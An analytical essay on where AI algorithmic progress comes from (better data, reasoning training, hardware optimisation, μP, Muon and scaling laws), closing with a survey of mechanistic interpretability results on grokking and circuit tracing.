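People usually think of algorithmic progress as improvements to the core algorithm. Byrnes estimates that these improvements, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced a less than tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold for SwiGLU and four other refinements together, and perhaps another twofold for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

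Methods for long texts include multi-query attention and its successors, which save memory, and YaRN, which adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to handle long ones. Byrnes thinks these methods matter a great deal but can't quantify the gain, because working with long texts wasn't practical before them and there is no earlier baseline for comparison.

Hardware optimisation can bring large savings too. FlashAttention, which rearranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory, made some training set-ups three times as fast. Byrnes argues that such gains are always limited, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a stored number can't take less than one bit. Much of the work is needed only because the hardware keeps changing, and engineers have to adapt their code to keep the same efficiency.

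Of the five kinds, hardware optimisation probably relied most on understanding. An engineer can calculate in advance how much data a chip must move and how rearranging the computation would reduce it, much as Hugging Face's team could calculate how much memory grouped-query attention would save. But this is an understanding of chips, and it doesn't help explain what makes a network learn well.

Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the core algorithm contributed only a factor of 5, while better data contributed 8, cheaper hardware 6 and optimisation 2.5. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the check shows only that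 his account is possible.

Byrnes is more skeptical of Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress was running at about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would give a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes allows for slower progress in the early years, but he still thinks Amodei must believe in a factor of at least 3,000, and he considers that far too high.

His best explanation is double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, connecting them causes delays, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, which is a real 1.5-fold improvement. But the chips are only as busy as they were before the purchase, so anyone who multiplies the 1.5 by the growth in compute counts part of that growth twice.

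Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Amodei contrasts his guess of fourfold a year with his team's earlier estimate of 1.68-fold, which he says left out efficiency and hardware. He apparently meant to include things that Byrnes counts separately, and Byrnes is right that nobody should then multiply the fourfold figure by the growth in compute. But Byrnes relies on published methods, while Amodei also knows Anthropic's unpublished ones. Byrnes concedes that Amodei knows more about training language models than almost anyone.

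### The case for data

Beren Millidge, another researcher whom Byrnes cites, argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers pay experts to write training material, use strong models to produce text for weaker ones, and filter out low-quality text. In the historical record, the compute saved this way looks the same as compute saved by a better algorithm.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea directly. They took an open training recipe and a public text collection typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe on new text. Because the models had learned from different kinds of text, they could not compare losses and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations of training compute, the newer data was worth a factor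 of 12 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

The data had changed a lot. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Modern collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate model to predict which documents will improve a language model. These are predictions, but they are based on the results of earlier trials and don't explain why a document helps. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observes that AI systems could find many improvements of this kind just by testing one collection of text against another.

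Patel and Han caution that the work on models was still important. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing instabilities and memory shortages that would otherwise have stopped them. A comparison at a fixed small scale does not capture this benefit. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text as well as good text. A study that Gundlach and colleagues cite offers some support for this. At 10 to 1,000 times the compute Patel and Han used, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. The comparison is loose because the studies use different collections and tests.

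### Reasoning training

Compute per unit of loss is a poor measure of progress after 2023, because much of that progress came from new stages of training. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best models have gained 14 points a year on a capability index that combines many benchmarks, while models without reasoning training have gained 6 (Epoch AI, 2026).

Figures from Anthropic show the same pattern in individual models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, compared pretraining loss with the company's own version of that index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only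 137.

Reasoning training began with an observation. In the OpenAI post on perplexity, Pachocki recounts that GPT-4 turned out to be good at using written-out reasoning, and that this motivated the company to train models for it. The observation narrowed the search, so the work was not blind trial and error. But Pachocki also stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so researchers had to wait for a model good enough to show this one.

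A single new training stage can look like several accelerations if companies adopt it at different times, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public index, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the second jump came from Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training late, whereas METR attributes most of it to help from AI. The two jumps were similar in size, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first, which favours nostalgebraist's explanation. However, METR had access to evidence that outsiders can't see.

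### What the NanoGPT speedrun records

Laboratories rarely publish the order in which they found their improvements, but all 82 records in the NanoGPT speedrun are public. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, an April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, classifies the contributions of people and AI agents to the speedrun.

The deeper ideas came both early and late. If search had simply used up the good ideas, the deeper ones would all have come early and the later records would have been small adjustments. Muon, a new optimiser with some theory behind it, was a breakthrough that arrived with the third record. Paired Head Attention, a form of attention that was also a fairly deep idea, came only with the 58th. Some gains in between needed hardly any thought. Byrnes mentions a 9% speed-up in 2024 that came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software on which the training program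 runs.

The contest's 33-fold gain is much larger than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found from all their changes at small scale. This is partly because they counted operations, whereas the contest measures time and so also rewards hardware optimisation. Contestants can also tune everything to one small model and one target, and their methods don't have to work anywhere else.

METR lists several limits in its note. The speedrun's history leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate trials per success from it. METR's later interviews help a little, but they covered only two contributors. An AI agent that proposes a good idea may have encountered it in published research or code. The contest also uses a model with 124 million parameters on eight GPUs, so it is weak evidence about the largest training runs. Agents had contributed little anyway. The Decoder reports that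 the best agent in METR's later tests improved on an already well-optimised record by about 1.5%.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on text from the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. In terms of perplexity, GPT-4's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1.

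Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, the decline should slow, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. So either something changed or the measurement is misleading.

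The curve could mislead somewhat. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. That would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the break. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact, and OpenAI grants that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the tokeniser change explains the shape of the curve. The fall within 2026 is large, and a change made in 2024 could not have caused it.

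In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to the results of long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. "Long-term research" could equally mean years of ablations or an explanation of training that finally produced results. Neither the footnote nor METR's fitted curve shows that understanding produced the acceleration.

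A plot of loss against date can't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wishes for the same plot with training compute on the x-axis. If the 2026 models lay on the old curve, compute would explain the fall in loss. If they lay well below it, OpenAI would have found better methods or better data, but the plot wouldn't show how it found them. Raschka expects some future gains to come from quite dull work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training text.

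The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that pretraining researchers developed some of their ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. This is weak evidence about whether the gains came from understanding, because people can get ideas from an explanation, from taste or from a long series of trials.

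The break is also much less visible in what the models can do. The same article reports that OpenAI's tracked progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's own figure of 14 for the period since late 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, might explain why loss breaks its trend while two capability indexes don't.

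Anthropic's disclosures point more clearly towards efficiency. Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and many used far fewer. He added that people tend to overestimate the figure. Better methods or better data must then account for much of the improvement, which fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Those methods could have come from efficient search as easily as from understanding, especially with agents running the trials. OpenAI's post doesn't record its researchers' predictions or failed trials, so it can't show which of the two produced OpenAI's methods either.

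## What deep learning theory can now predict

Published explanations of training offer more direct evidence than a company's loss curve, because we can check which ones let someone predict a training run's result in advance. The fullest inventory of them is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Jamie Simon and 13 co-authors published in April 2026. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" because they expect it to resemble physics. It would predict coarse averages, such as the loss or the typical size of an update, and ignore individual parameters. They cite five kinds of evidence for it: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple laws in the measurements, theories of hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. They also admit that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice,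 and that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

### Networks simple enough to solve

A deep linear network is a neural network without operations such as the cut at zero, so all it does is multiply its input by one matrix after another. A single matrix could represent anything it can represent, yet its training resembles that of a real network in some ways. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved its training exactly, for tidy data and a convenient starting point. In the two-layer version, the network learns each pattern in the data independently. If *s* is the strength of a pattern and *a* is how much of it the network has learned, then

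$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

Learning is slow while *a* is small, then speeds up, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. If one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and *a* starts at 0.001 for both, the network has learned half of the strong pattern after 1.04 units of time and half of the weak one after 3.45. The equation predicts that networks learn in stages, strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks do often learn simple functions before complicated ones. This helps explain how training works, but an engineer can't tell from it what to change.

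The smallest deep linear network multiplies its input by two numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and it also illustrates a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Only the product *w*₁*w*₂ affects the output, so the network has two parameters but behaves as if it had one. Watanabe showed that for a model that averages over all parameter values according to how well they fit *n* examples, the expected excess error on new data is about

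$$\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

In ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of parameters. That would make it 1 for this network, but it is ½. In large networks λ can be far below half the parameter count, which helps to explain why the older theory, which counted parameters, predicted that they would fail. The theory behind λ averages over all settings of the parameters, but real training follows gradients to one setting. Simon and colleagues regard researchers in this tradition as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

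Theorists also simplify by treating networks as infinitely large, much as physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. The main result is that very wide networks can train in two ways. If the last layer's starting weights are proportional to one over the square root of the width, the internal features barely change during training, which makes the mathematics easy. (Lyu and colleagues made their calculation about gated layers in this regime.) If those weights are instead proportional to one over the width, the network has to change its internal features to fit the data, as useful networks do. The difference also appears in small networks. In an experiment based on one by Chizat and colleagues, Simon's team trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly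 moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three neurons.

How far such results carry over depends on how similar different networks are, and in some respects they are surprisingly similar. Image generators turn random noise into pictures, and researchers have found that generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, although work from 2026 found that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

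### Two laws, partly explained

Theorists have explained part of a regularity called the edge of stability. Sharpness is a measure of how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss along that direction is ½*h*θ², where *h* is the sharpness. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta h)\,\theta$$

If η is 0.01 and *h* is 150, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ shrinks toward zero. If *h* is 250, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so θ grows without bound. The boundary is *h* = 2/η, which here is 200. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that during training, sharpness usually rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling.

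An explanation followed in 2022. When θ starts to swing back and forth, the parts of the loss that the simple formula leaves out push the network towards a region with less curvature, which reduces the swings. By 2025 researchers could model the whole path of training on realistic networks as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, and their quantitative predictions closely matched experiments. Nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. The predictions also assume that every training step uses the entire dataset, whereas language models train on small batches. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, a paper from September 2026, examines these dynamics in language models with up to a billion parameters, trained with a newer optimiser.

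Scaling laws are far more useful in practice, but theorists have explained less about them. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that no amount of either would remove. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of small runs. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much of the loss that comes from limited size. The formula predicts well within one family of models. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, used the data part of it to extrapolate from runs of about 120 billion tokens to 500 billion.

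Several theories could explain the shape of the curve. In one, text calls for a great many separate skills, and the *k*-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If a model with *N* parameters learns roughly the *N* most common skills, the loss that remains is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>N} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

which is a power law. This moves the question, because somebody still has to find out why skills have that distribution and what α is. No theory yet predicts the exponents reliably for realistic models, although Simon and colleagues see recent progress. An account based only on the data also has trouble with the finding of Gundlach's team that transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do.

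A theory of the scaling exponents would let researchers calculate how a new architecture changes α, and so identify a scale-dependent improvement before anyone trained a large model. For now, they have to train models of several sizes and fit a curve to the results.

### Why a wider network needs a smaller learning rate

Theory has been most useful in practice for setting the learning rate of a large model. In an ordinary set-up, the best learning rate depends on the network's width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token inside a layer. If a laboratory tunes the rate on a narrow model and copies it to a wide one, training may diverge. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting the settings as width changes so that the best rate stays the same. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it from the infinite-width limit.

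Each neuron in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j$$

At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and a sum of *n* terms grows only with the square root of *n*. Designers compensate by giving wide networks smaller starting weights.

The updates do not cancel like that. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. The direction of the move depends on the sign of the input *x*ⱼ, so that, on the example that produced the gradient, all *n* changes push the neuron's output the same way. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, then

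$$|\Delta h_i| \approx \eta\, n$$

At width 256 and a rate of 0.01, one step can change the neuron's output by about 2.56. At width 8,192 the same rate would change it by about 82, and training would probably blow up. (Real changes are smaller, because a batch contains many examples that pull in different directions, but the comparison between widths is what matters.) To bring the change back to 2.56, the rate has to fall by the factor by which the width grew:

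$$\eta_{8192} = 0.01 \times \frac{256}{8192} \approx 0.0003$$

Lowering the rate for the whole network would create a new problem. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and adds nothing up, so an update changes each number by about η at any width. At a rate of 0.0003 it would learn 32 times more slowly than in the narrow model. μP therefore treats the parts of the network differently:

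| Part of the network | Adam rate at width 256 | Adam rate at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Output layer | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Normalisation layers | 0.01 | 0.01 |

It also starts the output layer with smaller weights than usual and changes a scaling factor inside attention.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, found a much shorter way to the same rules. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. They showed that μP amounts to keeping the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and of each update to it, in proportion to

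$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}$$

where the two numbers are the sizes of the layer's output and input. For a hidden layer with equal input and output, that is a constant, however wide the network.

### The 2022 test and later revisions

The first large test appeared in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Yang, Hu and their colleagues made a narrow copy of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with a width of 256 instead of 4,096 and about 40 million parameters. They searched for good settings on the copy, then used them on the full model without tuning it. The search used 7% as much compute as the full training run. The full model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well overall as the published 13-billion-parameter model.

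The μP paper reports flaws in this comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding word order, and the μP model was trained at a higher numerical precision than the rerun because it kept having numerical problems. The evidence from BERT, an older kind of language model, is cleaner in one respect, because it compares copying settings from a small model to a large one with and without μP. Training diverged without μP, whereas the large model trained with μP beat a well-tuned baseline.

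Developers have widely adopted the idea. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) cite five openly documented projects that used variants of μP. They add that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, that configuration files suggest xAI used μP for Grok-2, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the 2022 work, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. In 2026 researchers still use μP-style rules for new designs, such as the models in *Byte Language Models* (2026), which have up to 3 billion parameters. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines μP with a rule for the length of training, so that one formula gives the learning rate for any width and duration. Published tests use models much smaller than the largest ones. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites studies of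 ordinary transformers with up to 10 billion parameters, and *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) transfers settings to a model with 7.2 billion.

The explanation has held up less well than the rule. The calculation above assumed that all *n* changes push in the same direction. Kosson's team tested this in language models and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights, and μP on its own makes the wide network's updates too small.

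Transfer works anyway because of weight decay, a common setting λ that shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step. Over a long run the shrinking and the updates balance, and the relative size of an update settles in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

People who use μP had learned from experience to raise the weight decay λ by the same factor by which they lower the learning rate η. If η falls from 0.01 to 0.0003125 while λ rises from 0.1 to 3.2, their product stays at 0.001. μP's correction then eventually disappears, leaving only a period of smaller steps early in training. Kosson and colleagues got most of the practical benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start.

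Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, instead attribute nearly all of μP's advantage to its faster learning rate for the embedding layer. They compared μP with a standard set-up in which every layer's learning rate already falls in proportion to width, and trained models with all 16 combinations of the four remaining differences. The standard set-up matched μP once they raised its embedding layer's rate, and the instabilities came back when they lowered that rate in μP. They also point out that μP's derivation assumes a fixed dataset and far fewer training steps than the width, neither of which is true of real language models.

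A purely fitted rule has even beaten μP in one large comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained models of four sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, at various learning rates and fitted the formula

$$\eta = 38.46\, N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$$

Zhou's team then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models using the fitted learning rate scored clearly higher on two broad knowledge tests than those using μP. Giving the embedding layer its own rate didn't help here, which is hard to reconcile with what Kalra and Barkeshli found. The team had to extend μP to depth, training length and mixture-of-experts layers together, so one of those extensions may be at fault. Still, an engineer choosing between the two methods would have good reason to try the fitted one.

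μP remains the best example of theory in use. Its inventors had a written explanation before the experiments, it told them how each rate should change, and other teams could apply it without their help. It also replaced expensive trials on large models with cheap ones on small models. But like batch normalisation, it seems to work partly for reasons its inventors did not give. They acknowledged one gap themselves. Copying settings is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a small width while the loss keeps improving at larger ones, and they had no explanation for why that should happen. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best rate approaches a fixed value as width grows, though only for linear networks.

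### How much theory contributed to Muon

Muon, the optimiser behind the third record in the NanoGPT speedrun, also has roots in work on the spectral norm. Any matrix can be written as a set of separate stretches, each in its own direction and with its own strength, or singular value. Muon takes the recent average of the gradients for a weight matrix, keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to about 1:

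$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W = -\eta\, UV^{\top}$$

If a gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both.

The argument for this update is that, to a first approximation, it lowers the loss more than any other update whose spectral norm is at most η. *A Note on the Convergence of Muon* (Li and Hong, 2025) credits this reading to Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse in 2024. Bernstein had already argued in 2023, with Yang and Simon, that the spectral norm was the right measure of an update's size. Bernstein and Newhouse also co-wrote *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the optimiser. So the central idea was available before the record, and the method's developers included people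 who knew it.

The same theory also predicts that one learning rate should work for models of different sizes, after a simple correction for the shape of each matrix, because Muon's updates have the same spectral norm at any width. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) relies on this prediction when it takes a rate tuned on models with 77 million parameters and uses it for models with 160 million and 354 million. This is an easy test to pass, since the small models did about equally well at several rates.

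Muon also owes much to trial and error. Keller Jordan, who created it, worked in a contest that selected optimisers by how fast they trained a model, and many optimisers with good arguments behind them have failed to beat AdamW. Muon does beat AdamW, but by varying amounts. Jordan's team reports that it learns over 30% more from the same data. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), small models trained with Muon have a loss 0.03 to 0.20 lower than those trained with AdamW. Moonshot AI, which adapted Muon for its large Kimi models, reported needing about half the compute, but a later independent comparison found smaller gains, according to notes titled *Muon: A Scalable Matrix Orthogonalization Optimizer for LLM Training*.

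The spectral-norm argument may not explain why Muon works. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) replaced the equal strengths with random ones, and also tried giving the weakest directions the largest updates. Both versions worked just as well. If Muon succeeded because its updates were the best possible under the spectral norm, both should have done worse. Shumaylov and colleagues think Muon helps because it allows a nearly ideal step size. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* offers a different analysis, in which Muon with weight decay keeps the spectral norm of the weights themselves within a limit. Simon's team lists what makes a good optimiser among its open problems.

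Researchers probably tried Muon because of theory, so it is better evidence than SwiGLU that understanding drives progress. But nobody seems to have predicted from theory that Muon would outperform other optimizers, or by how much.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain that deep learning theory explains results only after the fact, and the record mostly supports them. Engineers were training networks at the edge of stability before anyone had noticed it, researchers found scaling laws by measurement, and the proof of learning rate transfer appeared three years after the GPT-3 test. Simon and colleagues reply that physics often developed this way, and that Kepler, Boyle and Ohm all found laws that others explained later. That is a fair defence of the science, but it gives less support to the claim that theory will soon drive capabilities research.

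μP is the usual counterexample, but a sceptic can point out that people could have found its rules without the infinite-width theory. The short calculation about adding up *n* inputs already gives the main one, and a team could also find it by fitting a line to a few experiments. Some engineers who build language models say that they have had no use for the academic theories at all. Simon's team doesn't claim a complete theory of language models. They argue that "local theories" of small pieces can help well before anyone understands the whole, and cite scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer and theoretically motivated optimisers. Scaling laws are an odd item on that list, since their useful part is the fit.

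Trying something is also often quicker than deriving it. Zhou's team searched seven learning rates at each of four model sizes, which is at most 28 runs, and the resulting formula did better than the results of years of mathematics. This objection is strongest where trials are cheap and small models behave like large ones. It is weaker when a single run costs as much as a laboratory can afford, because the laboratory can't do many such runs. Engineers can also use theory to find bugs. Under μP, a wider model should do at least as well as a narrower one at every point in training, so a team that sees the opposite early in a run has probably made an error in its code.

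A more serious problem is that real data are hard to describe. Most solvable models learn from random numbers with a simple structure, which text doesn't resemble. Patel and Han found that newer data contributed more to past gains than newer training recipes did, so a theory of training that can't predict which documents help would leave out much of what developers improve. Simon's team agrees that the field also needs a theory of data, and hopes that a few statistics will turn out to matter most. Some regularities are already known, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages, but no published work shows anyone using such statistics to choose a better training set for a leading model.

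People have also been trying to develop a theory for decades without success, but large networks that work well have existed for little more than ten years. Researchers can record every weight and gradient in these networks, and few other scientists can observe what they study so completely. Far more people are now working on the problem, many of them from physics and mathematics. These are good reasons to expect more results, though they give little indication of how soon the results will be useful.

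AI may understand neural networks before people do. In April, Simon's team thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expected human experts to stay involved. AI models have since produced major results in mathematics, so that view now looks weaker. But AI may help more with some parts of the problem than others. A model good at proofs could extend the proof of learning rate transfer from linear networks to realistic ones, but a person or AI system would still have to notice that the assumptions fail after the first part of training, as Kosson's team did by measuring.

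A complete learning mechanics could predict how quickly the loss falls and which learning rate to use, but it still wouldn't identify the procedure a particular trained model uses to add two numbers or recognise a lie. Simon's team leaves that to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while they compare learning mechanics to physics.

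## What interpretability explains and whether it improves models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the computations inside a trained network in terms people can follow. An explanation should identify the quantities the network computes along the way and the steps that combine them. Matching the network's answers isn't enough, because two different procedures can give the same answers. The explanation should also correctly predict what happens when someone changes one of the intermediate quantities. Researchers can test this because they can delete or overwrite any number in a running network and observe the output.

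### Adding numbers by adding angles

Interpretability's clearest success concerns a single-layer transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 give 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

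The network had learned to treat numbers like positions on a clock face, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. It turns a number *a* into the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle and does the same for the second number, *b*. If *A* and *B* are the two angles, its attention and feed-forward layers then apply an identity from school trigonometry,

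$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

and a similar one for the sine, which together give the angle of the sum. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where α is the weight of each wave. Every cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when *c* is the correct remainder. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single one would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and the next number along 0.998. With the five that the network used, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

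The explanation passed demanding tests. The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting the waves' frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all other frequencies slightly improved it.

Nanda's team also used the explanation to study how training had progressed, tracking one loss computed with only the five frequencies and another computed with everything else. Both changed smoothly well before the jump in accuracy. The network had first memorised the training pairs and then gradually built the angle procedure. The jump came last, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Tracking the two losses during training could therefore have shown that the jump was coming while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. The team could not have made that forecast the first time, because they identified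 the five frequencies in the finished network.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since described the same trigonometric steps in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the explanation to redesign the network. One change limits the size of the network's internal numbers, and another makes it combine the two inputs without regard to their order. Both remove freedom that a network could use for memorising, so the redesigned networks were expected to skip the long memorising stage entirely. The paper reports faster learning on addition and uses multiplication as a further test.

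This is a small example of progress driven by understanding, because researchers used the explanation to identify the change before anyone tried it. However, the change worked by building knowledge of the task into the network, which Sutton's bitter lesson warns against. Nobody has a correct procedure for writing a legal brief that they could build in the same way.

### Features and circuits in large models

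Large language models are harder to explain, partly because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives an example with three neurons, where the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

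Sparse autoencoders are a tool for undoing it. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. If *x* is the list of activations, it computes

$$f = \max(0,\, W_{\text{in}}x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{out}}f$$

and learns by making

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

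as small as possible. The first part penalises a poor reconstruction of *x*, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry of *f*, called a feature, will stand for one concept that a person can recognise.

Circuit tracing connects features into a chain of steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to replace all of a model's feed-forward layers. They then drew a graph for a single prompt, showing which features raise or lower the activity of others as the model computes the next token. Even after they remove the parts with little influence, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so a person has to group the features by hand.

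Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models, using 30 million features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model a sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was also asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it started the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended.

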